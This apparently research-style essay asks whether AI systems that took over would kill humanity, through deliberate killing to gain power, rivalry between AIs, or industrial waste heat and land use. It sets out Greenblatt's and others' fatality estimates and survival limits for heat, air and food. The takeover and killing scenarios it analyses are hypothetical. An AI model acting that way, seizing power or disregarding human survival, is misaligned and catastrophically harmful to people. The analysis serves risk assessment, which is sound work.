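An AI's need for people is the least speculative motive for sparing them, and it requires no kindness, but it would end once the AI could do without them. One reader objected that AI Impacts did not try to answer, from the AI's point of view, the interesting question of how long an AI would need people. In Critch's production web, firms replace human workers openly because it is profitable, so nobody would treat the practice as a warning. Dependence on people protects the habitat while the machines are few, which is also when they damage it least.

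### When slight concern would fail

Christiano thinks an AI that doesn't care about people at all could kill them incidentally while taking resources, but he considers three other ways for humanity to die more likely. In one, AIs that are still fairly weak kill people on purpose to win or hold power. The other two can ruin the human habitat even if the AIs involved have some concern for people.

He considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely cause of human death after a takeover. The AIs as a group lose almost nothing from a month's delay, but any one of them can lose a great deal. Suppose two rivals have industries of equal size that double every month. If one rival pauses for a month to protect Earth, its industry ends up half the size of the other's, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. If the industries double once a year, its share falls only to about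 48.5 percent, but even that loss is hundreds of millions of times greater than one part in 60 billion. An AI would need much more than slight concern to accept it.

The rivals could avoid the loss by pausing together, and both would prefer that if they cared slightly about people. Greenblatt thinks AIs could probably negotiate well enough to do this. Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead. If he is right, people face less danger from competition, but their survival depends on the preferences of one system.

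Sparing people would also require a larger sacrifice from an impatient AI. If it valued everything 5 percent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would make it lose about 0.4 percent of what it wanted, or one part in 250 instead of one in 60 billion. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would have less reason to seize power, since much of the reward would lose its value before it arrived, and more reason to accept a deal with people. Companies do train AI systems to finish their work quickly, but an AI that hurries through a task may still care about what happens over the next century.

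Finally, the AI might want something from Earth in particular. Christiano's example is an AI that cares about turning this planet into a giant data centre. Such an AI couldn't use distant galaxies instead, so it would have to give up much of its goal to spare the habitat. An AI could pick up a goal of this kind quite easily, since everything in its training would concern Earth.

Greenblatt mentions the possibility that the AI would care slightly about sparing people but never get around to it. Human organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that take few resources and have nothing to do with their main work. He thinks an AI capable of running an industry on that scale is unlikely to fail in this way, though he doesn't rule it out.

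### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt weighed these considerations in an early comment on Soares's post. He gave a 50 percent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that if it did, it would kill everyone, which made extinction about 33 percent likely. He later edited the comment to say that he thought both outcomes were notably less likely, with perhaps a 40 percent chance that more than half of all people die and a 20 percent chance that more than 99 percent do.

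His fullest account is *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. Assuming that misaligned AIs have taken over, he expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25 percent. He divides the deaths into those caused by industrial expansion, by the takeover itself, and by AIs that want to kill or alter people. Side effects on the habitat fall under industrial expansion, which he gives a 25 percent chance of killing a large fraction of humanity and a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. Industrial expansion therefore accounts for more than half of the extinction risk he estimates.

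His 25 percent estimate starts from an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. If they do, he gives a 20 percent chance that something such as impatience or rivalry overrides that motive, which he lowers to 15 percent because the motive might turn out to be large. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives about a 72 percent chance that people are safe from industrial expansion, which leaves 28 percent. He lowers this to 25 percent because the AIs might not want to expand quickly.

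The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 85 percent figure, for which he gives motives but no calculation. The reader who doubted the aliens accepted the structure of the argument but put the figure at no more than 10 to 15 percent. At 15 percent, the chance of being safe falls from about 72 percent to about 13. The reader also gave a numerical example of slight care. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 for every star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars, so it would delay its expansion to avoid killing them. Its care would still be slight, because eight million stars are less than a hundredth of one percent of the Milky Way. The reader gave about a 1 percent chance that training would produce such an AI.

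John Clark Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, objected to the middle of the range because he expects either very few people to die or nearly everyone. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight as hard as they could, and would either win or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. Billions could die as bystanders while the rest survived only if the AI cared enough about people to take over without killing them, but too little to avoid the deaths its industry caused afterwards. He compares the possible outcomes to those of airliner crashes, which seldom kill about half of the people on board. His figures imply that about 89 percent of people would die if AI took over.

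Levin is probably right that people would resist. But an AI would kill resisters because they threatened it, and nobody could threaten an AI that was already prepotent. Such an AI could ignore or confine resisters. Levin's argument applies best to an AI that starts to ruin the habitat before its control is secure, and in that case many of the deaths would be deliberate rather than side effects.

The chance that Earth becomes unlivable also differs from the chance of extinction. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared very slightly about people might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere, while keeping the survivors in a shelter. Or it might scan their brains and keep them only as software, which he thinks could take as little as a trillionth of its resources. He thinks preserving Earth would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. An AI willing to devote more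 than the first amount but less than the second would save people in some form but not preserve Earth. Cappelen and colleagues might not call that survival, since they count humanity as lost if people live on but can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives.

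## How narrow the conditions for human life are

An "unlivable" Earth can mean one where unprotected people can't survive, where farming fails, or where even shelters can't keep people alive. An unprotected human body tolerates only certain ranges of heat, air and pressure. Farming can fail in weather that a warmly dressed person would find merely unpleasant. In a shelter, survival depends mostly on whether the machines that supply cool air, oxygen and food keep running. Humanity dies out only if conditions pass the limits of the body and of farming everywhere, and the shelters fail too.

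### Heat

Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, used basic physics to work out when a body can no longer get rid of its heat. A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat. The body's core stays near 37 °C and the skin at 35 °C or slightly below, and heat flows outwards only because the skin is cooler. The skin passes the heat to the air directly or by evaporating sweat. If the air is hotter than the skin, only evaporating sweat can cool the body.

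Sweat evaporates quickly in dry air but slowly in humid air, where much of it drips off without cooling the body. The *wet-bulb temperature*, which combines heat and humidity in one number, is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. This is the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce. In air at 40 °C, the wet-bulb temperature is about 21 °C if the humidity is 15 percent, but about 35 °C if the humidity is 70 percent. At a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, even perfect sweating in front of a fan cannot bring the skin below 35 °C, so the body's core warms up. Death follows when the core reaches about 42 °C.

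Sherwood and Huber estimate that people could not survive a six-hour peak wet-bulb temperature much above 35 °C, though they say the figure could be off by a degree or two. The limit is generous because it assumes a person who is naked, soaked with water, out of the sun, in gale-force wind and doing no work.

Sherwood and Huber also estimated how much the planet would have to warm before the air reached this limit. In weather data for 1999 to 2008, the highest wet-bulb temperatures anywhere were about 30 to 31 °C, and the most common yearly peak was 26 to 27 °C. If the peaks rose by 5 °C, a few places would pass 35 °C, and if they rose by 8.5 °C, the most common peak would reach it. In their climate model, the peaks rose by only 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the planet. A few places would therefore pass the limit after about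 7 °C of global warming, and the most common peak would reach it after a little over 11 °C. They conclude that 11 to 12 °C of warming would put most of today's population in places that pass the limit. In later climate models, the first cases occur with less warming. According to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*, the Persian Gulf and South Asia could occasionally pass 35 °C after 3 to 4 °C of warming.

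Even 12 °C of global warming would leave some places where people could survive the heat. Suppose the wet-bulb temperature on a high plateau now peaks at 15 °C each year. If that peak rose 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, which is doubtful, it would reach 35 °C only after about 27 °C of warming. Heat could therefore cause mass death long before it caused extinction.

### What happens to people in hot chambers

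Researchers at Pennsylvania State University were the first to test the 35 °C wet-bulb limit on people. According to *Critical environmental limits for young, healthy adults (PSU HEAT Project)*, they recruited 25 healthy adults aged 18 to 34. Each volunteer swallowed a capsule that measured core temperature, then pedalled very gently in a sealed chamber, wearing a T-shirt and shorts. After half an hour, the researchers raised either the heat or the humidity every five minutes until the volunteer's core temperature began to climb steadily. In *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021) report that this happened at wet-bulb temperatures of 30 to 31 °C in humid air and 25 to 28 °C in hot, dry air, and that no volunteer reached 35 °C.

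*Why not 35°C?* (Vecellio, Huber and Kenney, 2024) explains the difference. The volunteers' skin warmed to between 36 and 38.5 °C instead of staying at 35 °C, so heat flowed out of the core less easily. Sweat glands also have a maximum output, and after hours in humid air their pores can swell and release less. In hot, dry air, sweat evaporates freely, but the air heats the body faster than the sweat can cool it. A single wet-bulb figure therefore cannot describe the limit in every climate. However, the volunteers were not used to heat and the chamber had little moving air, so people in the tropics might do somewhat better.

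The Pennsylvania limits mark the point where the body starts to warm, not the point where it dies. The University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance* describes how Robert Meade and colleagues at the university estimated the limits of 12 volunteers, then brought them back for up to nine hours in conditions just beyond those limits, at 42 °C and 57 percent humidity. Their core temperatures rose throughout. The university says many volunteers could not finish, while the magazine Grist says only a few could not, and gives an estimate that heatstroke would follow after about ten hours. The wet-bulb temperature in the chamber works out at about 34 °C, so the trial is good evidence that the body keeps warming beyond its limit, but weaker evidence that the limit is as low as 31 °C.

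People sitting still can tolerate more heat. In *Core temperature-dependent leukocyte and neutrophil responses during prolonged heat exposure* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026), young adults did light office work in a hot chamber while drinking plenty of fluids. They stayed for eight hours at wet-bulb temperatures of 32 to 33 °C. At 34 to 35 °C, some stayed for eight hours, but others had to leave after less than three. The researchers stopped a trial if the participant's core temperature reached 39 °C, well before heatstroke.

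Age lowers the limit considerably. In the model from *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, older adults' survival limits fall to a wet-bulb temperature of about 22 °C in the worst conditions. Consistent with this, *The existential risk space of climate change* notes that people died in Europe's 2003 heatwave at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C.

People can therefore survive a heatwave whose conditions are classed as "non-survivable". A study that the Australian National University (ANU) summarised in 2026 examined six past heatwaves, including ones in Seville and in Larkana, Pakistan, and found that all six passed non-survivable thresholds. Five of them were associated with at least 1,000 deaths each, according to ANU's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring*. Those are terrible losses, but most people in the affected areas lived,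 because they found shade, water or a cool room, or because the worst hours ended before their bodies overheated. A hotter planet would be deadlier mainly because nights and winters would bring less relief.

Air conditioning can keep people alive beyond any of these limits as long as it works. Sherwood and Huber doubt that it could protect most of humanity, because billions of people could not afford it, it would not help most livestock or anyone who worked outdoors, and every power cut would threaten lives.

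### Air, pressure and radiation

The highest permanent town in the world is La Rinconada, a gold-mining settlement about 5,100 metres up in the Peruvian Andes. The air there is still 21 percent oxygen, but the pressure is only a little over half that at sea level, so breathing it is like breathing air with about 11 percent oxygen at sea level. Tens of thousands of people live in the town, though many develop chronic mountain sickness, in which the body makes so many red blood cells that the blood thickens. At the top of Everest, the equivalent is about 7 percent. A few climbers get there without bottled oxygen, but nobody can stay. With much less oxygen than that, people lose consciousness almost at once and die within minutes.

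The atmosphere contains about 150,000 tonnes of oxygen for every person alive, and a person uses roughly 0.3 tonnes a year. If plants stopped making oxygen, human breathing alone would take about half a million years to use it up. Of the conditions on Critch and Krueger's list, oxygen has the largest reserve, although Critch's production-web stories end with it gradually running out.

Carbon dioxide is dangerous at concentrations far too low to kill by displacing oxygen. Outdoor air now contains about 430 parts per million. In 2012 Usha Satish and colleagues found that people made worse decisions in a room at 1,000 parts per million and much worse ones at 2,500. Christopher Rodeheffer and colleagues found no such effect in submariners at 15,000, so researchers still dispute whether low levels cause mild impairment. American safety authorities allow workers an average of 5,000 over a working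 day and treat 40,000 as immediately dangerous. At around 100,000, or 10 percent of the air, people pass out within minutes and can die. In 1986 a cloud of the gas escaped from Lake Nyos in Cameroon and suffocated about 1,700 people in nearby villages.

If carbon dioxide rose worldwide, however, heat would become the greater danger long before the air became unbreathable. Going from 430 parts per million to 5,000, the American workplace limit, takes about three and a half doublings. Sherwood and Huber cite a range of 1.9 to 4.5 °C of eventual warming for each doubling, which gives roughly 7 to 16 °C. That much warming could make much of the inhabited world too hot to live in.

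Pressure has the widest safe range. When it falls, people run short of oxygen well before the low pressure itself harms them. Apollo astronauts lived for days at about a third of sea-level pressure because their cabin held almost pure oxygen. At about 6 percent of sea-level pressure, water boils at body temperature, and no breathing mask can help. At about four times sea-level pressure, the nitrogen in ordinary air makes divers feel drunk, though divers who breathe other gas mixtures have lived for weeks at much higher pressures.

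A radiation dose of 4 to 5 sieverts received over a short time kills about half of the people exposed if they get no treatment. Natural sources give the average person about 0.0024 sieverts a year. A metre or two of packed earth blocks most radiation from outside, so a simple cellar is useful protection even without power, if people have clean food and water.

### Food

People have coped with cold far better than with humid heat. They hunted mammoths in the Siberian Arctic about 45,000 years ago, and some Siberian towns have winter temperatures below −50 °C. Clothing and fire protect people from cold, but crops need warmth and light for months at a time. If the planet darkened, harvests would usually fail while people could still go outside.

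The best-studied version of this danger is smoke from a nuclear war. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues simulated wars in which burning cities sent between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocked sunlight and cooled the surface. They then modeled major crops and sea fisheries under the new climates. With the least soot, the calories from crops fell by an average of 7 percent over the first five years. With the most, they fell by about 90 percent within three or four years. The researchers estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war producing that much soot. Australia and New Zealand could still feed their own populations in the model, so humans would not go extinct in it. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop and that people wouldn't switch to new kinds of food on a large scale.

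Soot from a large nuclear war would dim the sun for most of a decade, and stored food would not last that long. The world's cereal stocks equal about 30 percent of a year's consumption, or nearly four months' supply. Less than half of all cereals go directly to people, and the rest mostly becomes animal feed, fuel or waste. If people ate the whole stock themselves, it might last eight or nine months.

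David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce have argued since 2014 that unusual foods could make up the food shortfall. Factories could turn wood into sugar, and bacteria that feed on natural gas could provide protein. Seaweed tolerates weaker light than most crops. Florian Jehn and colleagues (2024) simulated its growth in the tropical oceans after a nuclear war and found that farms could supply the equivalent of 45 percent of human food demand within 9 to 14 months, partly as animal feed and fuel. The main constraint was how fast people could build the farms.

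These proposals make it considerably less likely that a loss of sunlight would kill everyone, but they depend on conditions that an AI-run industry might remove. The factories and boats need fuel and people free to run them. Seaweed still needs some light, and a shell of solar collectors around the sun could leave Earth with none. The darkness could also outlast a nuclear winter, because soot washes out within years and the collectors would stay up for as long as something maintained them.

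Heat damages harvests too. Chuang Zhao and colleagues (2017) estimated that each degree of global warming cuts average maize yields by about 7 percent and wheat yields by about 6 percent if farmers do not adapt. A crude linear extrapolation implies that 7 °C of warming would destroy about half the maize crop, when only small areas would have passed Sherwood and Huber's limit for the body. Farmers could move north and plant other crops, but famine might kill more people than heatstroke with that much warming.

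Water, too, matters mostly because we need it to grow food. A person drinks two or three litres a day, but growing the food they eat in a day takes at least 2,000 litres. Desalination plants could therefore supply enough drinking water for everyone without supplying enough to grow their food.

### What other living things provide

Farming depends on other species and on natural cycles, though people have replaced some of what these provide. Factories fix nitrogen from the air to make fertiliser, and about half of humanity eats food grown with it. Farmers can pollinate fruit trees by hand, and the staple grains would survive even if every pollinating insect died, because they pollinate themselves or rely on wind.

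Other services have no known substitute on a similar scale. One is photosynthesis, which captures the energy in nearly all food. Another is decay, in which soil microbes and fungi break down dead matter and return its nutrients to plants. A third is the supply of fresh water. Sunlight evaporates seawater, and about 110,000 cubic kilometres of rain and snow fall on land each year, while the world's desalination plants produce about 35 cubic kilometres. In its 2019 assessment, IPBES concluded that most of what nature provides is not fully replaceable and some is irreplaceable.

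The lack of substitutes at scale is a strong reason to expect mass death if the living world collapsed, but it leaves open whether a small group could survive. A few thousand people in a shelter would only need to recycle their own water, as astronauts already do, not replace the world's rainfall.

### Biosphere 2

The most ambitious attempt to find out was Biosphere 2, a sealed glass enclosure in the Arizona desert. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* gives its size as 12,700 square metres, with a small rainforest, savanna, desert, marsh and ocean as well as a farm. Eight people entered in 1991 and stayed for two years. They were supposed to live on what the enclosure produced, with only energy and information coming in from outside.

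*A paradigm of fragile Earth in Priestley's bell jar* reports that oxygen in the Biosphere 2 enclosure fell from 20.9 percent of the air to 14.2 percent over 16 months, and the managers had to pump more in. At the enclosure's altitude, 14.2 percent gave the crew about as much oxygen as people get at 4,000 metres or higher. People in the Andes live with less, but they are used to it, and the Biosphere 2 crew were doing hard farm work on short rations.

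The cause puzzled the project's scientists at first. The builders had filled the enclosure with soil rich in organic matter, and as microbes digested it, they used up oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide should have built up in the air and revealed what was happening, but bare concrete absorbed much of it and turned it into calcium carbonate, the main mineral in limestone. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* adds that a slow leak contributed to the loss.

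The same soil outdoors would have done no harm, because the atmosphere is so large. Biosphere 2 held about 200,000 cubic metres of air, or roughly 6 tonnes of oxygen for each crew member, compared with 150,000 tonnes for each person on Earth. A mistake too small to have a noticeable effect on the whole planet can make a small closed system fail within months. The other species inside fared worse than the crew. Joel Cohen and David Tilman (1996) reported that 19 of the 25 vertebrate species had died out, along with all the pollinating insects.

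Biosphere 2 also used an average of 700 kilowatts of power, or nearly 90 per person, while average energy use worldwide is about 2.5 kilowatts per person. Much of that power went to cooling a glass building in a desert, so the figure is a poor guide to the minimum a shelter would need, though cooling needs would be at least as great on an overheated Earth.

Later projects did better by being simpler and relying more on machines. *Microbiomes of air dust* describes Lunar Palace 1, a sealed habitat in Beijing with a floor area of 160 square metres, where eight volunteers took turns living, four at a time, for a total of 370 days. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement* reports on another sealed habitat, where automatic controls kept the temperature between 22 and 27 °C for 180 days and crew members made adjustments by hand during maintenance. Both experiments are encouraging about the biology.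 But Biosphere 2 failed through a slow chemical process that took more than a year to become serious, so runs of 180 or 370 days are weak evidence about whether a sealed habitat would last for generations.

### Whether shelters could save the species

People with Stone Age tools settled nearly every land habitat outside Antarctica. This fits RAND researcher Vermeer's expectation, in Scientific American, that people could retreat to the poles. But Arctic hunters lived on seals and caribou, and trucks carry food up to La Rinconada from farms lower down. These settlements show that people can live at the edges of a working biosphere, but they are weaker evidence that people could live without one.

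Several researchers have proposed refuges to help people survive a catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2008 that a refuge might take in people who already live by hunting or subsistence farming, since survivors would need those skills when they came out. Alexey Turchin and Brian Green (2017) proposed converting nuclear submarines. A submarine's reactor can run for decades and power equipment that makes oxygen from seawater, so food usually limits the length of a voyage. Nick Beckstead (2015) was less enthusiastic about building refuges, partly because submarines, bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection, and few disasters would kill everyone else but spare the people in a new refuge.

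Most of these plans assume that the planet recovers. A refuge stocked for ten years works if the sky clears in eight, but if AI-run industry kept the planet hot or dark permanently, the people inside would have to grow food indefinitely, and power would become the main constraint.

Shelters that grow food under lamps would need roughly 10,000 watts of electricity per person. This assumes that lamps turn half their electricity into light that plants can use, plants turn 4 percent of that light into plant matter, and people can eat half of the plant matter. Only 1 percent of the electricity then becomes food, and a person needs about 100 watts of food. Feeding eight billion people this way would take 80,000 gigawatts, four times all the energy humanity uses today. Feeding 10,000 people would take 100 megawatts, which a single small power station could supply. Microbes fed on hydrogen could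 probably make food with several times less electricity. Shelters could therefore plausibly keep the species alive, but they could not save most people.

The power station would also need spare parts. A few dozen people live through months of darkness and isolation at the South Pole research station, which has a greenhouse, but aircraft and tractors bring its fuel, most of its food and its replacement pumps every summer. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but they also depend on deliveries. A shelter for 10,000 people could stockpile decades' worth of pumps and lamps, but it could not run the industries that make them. Once the stockpile ran out, its inhabitants would have to rely on equipment simple enough to build themselves, and nobody has shown that such equipment could keep a sealed habitat running.

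Finally, the industry outside would have to leave the shelter alone. A shelter occupies land, draws water and must release heat, and an indifferent AI that wanted the site would have no reason to build around it. People could hide in remote places or deep underground, which might work for a long time if the AI's industry expanded slowly or stopped short of covering the planet. But they would survive only as long as the AI didn't need the space they occupied. Human fragility therefore easily explains how a large change to the habitat could cause mass death, but extinction would also require the change to outlast the shelters or reach them.

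The table sets out the limits and shows whether each condition would first defeat the unprotected body, farming or the shelters.

| Condition | Approximate limit | What fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Humid heat | Wet-bulb temperature of 30 to 34 °C for several hours, depending on activity; 35 °C at most | The unprotected body, starting with older people |
| Lasting global warming | Maize yields fall by about 7 percent per degree; 11 to 12 °C makes most inhabited places too hot at times | Farming, in most regions |
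| Cold and darkness | Too little warmth or light for a growing season | Farming |
| Oxygen | About 11 percent at sea-level pressure for permanent life | The unprotected body |
| Carbon dioxide | 5,000 parts per million for a working day; 40,000 is immediately dangerous | The unprotected body, though the resulting warming would do harm earlier |
| Low air pressure | A little over half of sea level for permanent life in ordinary air | The unprotected body, through lack of oxygen |
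| Radiation | 4 to 5 sieverts in a short time kills about half of people | The unprotected body |
| Fresh water | 2 to 3 litres a day to drink; at least 2,000 litres a day to grow food | Farming |
| Power and spare parts | About 10 kilowatts per person to grow food under lamps | Shelters |

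## How large an industry would have to be to break those conditions

Heat is the easiest of these conditions to calculate, because the planet's gains and losses must balance. Sunlight brings an average of 340 watts to each square metre of the planet, counting the night side. Clouds, ice and pale ground reflect about 30 percent of this. The planet absorbs the other 240 watts or so and radiates the same amount away as infrared. If machines add heat, the surface warms until it radiates the extra heat as well.

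### The heat that would warm Earth by 10 °C

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance as

*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + *Q* = *τσT*⁴

The left side is the energy coming in. *S* is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance from the sun, *A* is the share of that sunlight the planet reflects, and *Q* is the heat from machines per square metre. The right side is the energy going out. *T* is the surface temperature in kelvin, *σ* is a physical constant, and *τ* is the share of the surface's radiation that effectively escapes through the atmosphere. Greenhouse gases warm the planet by lowering *τ*, while waste heat warms it by raising *Q*, so switching to clean energy would not remove the problem.

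*Q* is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, because people use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) and Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

According to the equation, *Q* would have to be about 35 watts per square metre, or about 870 times today's level, to warm the surface from its average of 288 kelvin (15 °C) to 298 kelvin (25 °C). People who discuss the question online often use a similar figure, a thousandfold increase for 10 °C of warming. But the equation leaves out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight.

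The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, included these feedbacks when it estimated in 2021 that Earth sheds only about 1.2 extra watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Ten degrees of warming would therefore take about 12 watts per square metre, which is 300 times today's waste heat. Across the whole planet, that is about 6,000 terawatts, or 5 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Industry would reach 300 times today's energy use after a little over eight doublings, because 2⁸ is 256.

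The table gives the same calculation for the three thresholds that Balbi and Lingam use, and for 10 °C.

| Warming | Why it matters | Multiple of today's energy use, without feedbacks | With the IPCC's feedback value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Global biodiversity collapses in one set of simulations | 510 | 180 |
| 10 °C | Close to the level at which heat makes most inhabited places deadly at times | 870 | 300 |
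| 12 °C | Passes that level | 1,050 | 360 |
| 42 °C | Water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere and the planet starts to lose its oceans | 4,300 | 1,300, very uncertain |

The IPCC's very likely range for the feedback value is about 0.5 to 1.8 watts per square metre per degree, so ten degrees of warming could take about 125 to 450 times today's energy use. The higher multiple is less than two doublings above the lower. The feedback value may also fall as the planet warms, in which case the true multiple is lower than 300.

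Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against climate simulations of the heat that industry in the United States and western Europe might release in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming in those regions, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The agreement is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the figures for global warming, because wind can carry heat out of a region but not off the planet.

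### Published limits

Other writers have calculated similar limits. The physicist Tom Murphy assumed that energy use would keep growing by 2.3 percent a year, which multiplies it by ten each century. At that rate, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, according to UC San Diego, where he works. Murphy wanted to show that such growth has to end, not to make a prediction. Energy use would reach 300 times today's level in about 250 years, so the planet would become deadly to most people about 150 years before its surface got hot enough to boil water.

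The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas asked how many microscopic robots the planet could support. *Re: Understanding nanotech* (1999) quotes a message from that year in which Robert Bradbury told a mailing list that Freitas's answer, in terms of power, was between 100 and 1,000 kilowatts per person. With the six billion people then alive, that is 600 to 6,000 terawatts. The top of this range is the lethal amount, which would warm Earth by about 10 °C. Another member of the list, considering only how much energy was available, had suggested 10,000 kilowatts per person, ten times the lethal amount.

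*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) applies the idea to self-copying machines that eat living things. They would need about 100 million joules to process each kilogram, and this energy would end up as heat. Freitas calculated that if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, they would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines would release heat faster and be easier to detect. In his scenario, however, the machines kill people by eating the biosphere, and the heat mostly serves as a warning.

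In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how far an economy of self-reproducing robot factories could grow. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They think energy use could grow between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold. To calculate how many robots Earth could support, they assume robots could use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, or about 10,000 terawatts. If that much energy came from nuclear reactions instead of sunlight, it would add about 20 watts per square metre and warm the planet by roughly 16 °C. Davidson and Hadshar note that Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the sun. But people would be in mortal danger long before that, at about a twentieth of the sunlight the planet absorbs, so industry could pass the limits of human survival while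 still well short of its own.

### Where the energy comes from

Balbi and Lingam estimate that converting a fuel's energy into useful work typically loses at least half of it as heat. The work itself then turns into heat through friction and electrical resistance. A more efficient factory can make more goods per joule, but every joule it uses still warms the planet.

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all their heat is new. A typical nuclear power station gives off about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Today's reactors could not heat the planet to a lethal temperature because they would run out of fuel. The uranium that mining surveys have identified, about 8 million tonnes, would release roughly 3.5 × 10²¹ joules in ordinary reactors. At 6,000 terawatts, this would last about a week. Lethal waste heat would require either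 fusion, which no power station yet uses, or reactors that extract far more energy from uranium, together with a way to collect uranium from seawater. Seawater contains enough deuterium, a fusion fuel, to boil the oceans thousands of times over.

Fossil fuels would do their damage mainly through carbon dioxide. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects cheap oil to run out once an automated economy has grown severalfold. Coal and natural gas could last much longer, and he thinks the climate would limit their use before supplies did. Burning the known reserves of all three would release about 3,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If emissions started from today's 38 billion tonnes a year and doubled every year, those reserves would last about six and a half years. Total warming would eventually reach roughly 4 to 5 °C, which would badly damage farming but leave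 most places below the human body's limit for heat.

Solar panels add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. In Balbi and Lingam's formula, the extra heat is (*A* − *A*ₛ)/(1 − *A*ₛ) of the energy that panels absorb, where *A* is the share of sunlight that would be reflected without the panels and *A*ₛ is the share the panels reflect. If *A* is 0.3 and the panels reflect nothing, the extra heat is 30 percent of the energy they absorb.

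They describe the result as a lower bound, partly because real panels turn only some of the light they absorb into electricity. If 100 units of sunlight fall on pale desert, the ground reflects 30 of them. A black panel in the same place absorbs all 100 and turns 20 into electricity. The planet gains 30 units of heat for those 20 units of electricity, which is half as much heat per unit of electricity as a nuclear station adds. Panels over forest or sea add very little heat because those surfaces are already dark.

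Solar power mainly takes up land. At 20 percent efficiency, panels average about 40 watts per square metre over a year, so 6,000 terawatts would require 150 million square kilometres, which is all the land on Earth. Covering all of the world's roughly 28 million square kilometres of desert and other barren land would supply about 1,100 terawatts, or 55 times today's energy use. Further expansion on land would replace forests, pasture or crops. If the panels went onto farmland next, they would cover nearly all of it by the time energy use reached 150 times today's level.

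An industry that ran on solar power could therefore cause famine after six or seven doublings, before waste heat became lethal. It could also avoid causing famine by building on the open ocean or in space. An AI that gave farming no weight would choose among land, ocean and space by cost.

### Whether a shade could cancel the heat

People or machines could offset waste heat by reducing the sunlight that reaches Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere, shades in space, and even moving the planet into a wider orbit. To cancel 12 watts per square metre, a shade would have to block about 5 percent of sunlight. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles blocked about 3 watts per square metre at their peak and settled out within two or three years. Using particles to cancel the heat would therefore take the equivalent of several such eruptions at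 a time, and someone would have to keep replacing the particles.

The larger difficulty is that the heat keeps doubling. If a shade has to block 5 percent of sunlight now, it has to block 10 percent after one more doubling and 80 percent after four. Crops would fail from lack of light well before that. At one doubling a year, a shade would give people at most four more years, and if it failed, the heat would return quickly because the machines would still be running. A shade could be a lasting solution if the industry stopped growing.

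An indifferent AI would also have little reason to build one, because machines lose only a little efficiency in hotter surroundings. The most efficient engine possible turns 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*h is the temperature of its heat source and *T*c is that of its surroundings. For steam at 600 kelvin, this fraction falls from 52 percent when the surroundings are at 288 kelvin to about 50 percent at 298. Ten degrees of warming would therefore reduce a power station's output by only about 3 percent. Even the 42 °C of warming that would eventually cause Earth to lose its oceans would reduce it by only about 13 percent. The difficulty of cooling machines would not stop the industry before people died.

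### Boiling the oceans

The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water at an average of about 4 °C. Heating it all to 100 °C takes about 5.4 × 10²⁶ joules, and turning it into steam takes another 3.2 × 10²⁷. To do both within ten years, an industry would have to add heat at a rate of about 12 million terawatts, which is 600,000 times today's energy use and nearly 70 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

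That is 19 doublings from today, while 10 °C of warming takes about eight. The industry would have to grow by another factor of 2,000 after it had made most inhabited places deadly. The boiling would therefore matter only to people living in shelters. People who debate whether an AI would go that far can overlook the danger from an AI that stops much earlier.

### Blocking the light

Collectors in space could make Earth too cold by blocking sunlight. With the IPCC's feedback value, a loss of 5 percent of sunlight would cool the planet by about 10 °C, making it considerably colder than in the last ice age. But if the collectors were spread evenly around the sun, they would have to capture 5 percent of its whole output to have this effect. That is about 2 × 10²⁵ watts, a trillion times today's energy use, which would take 40 doublings to reach.

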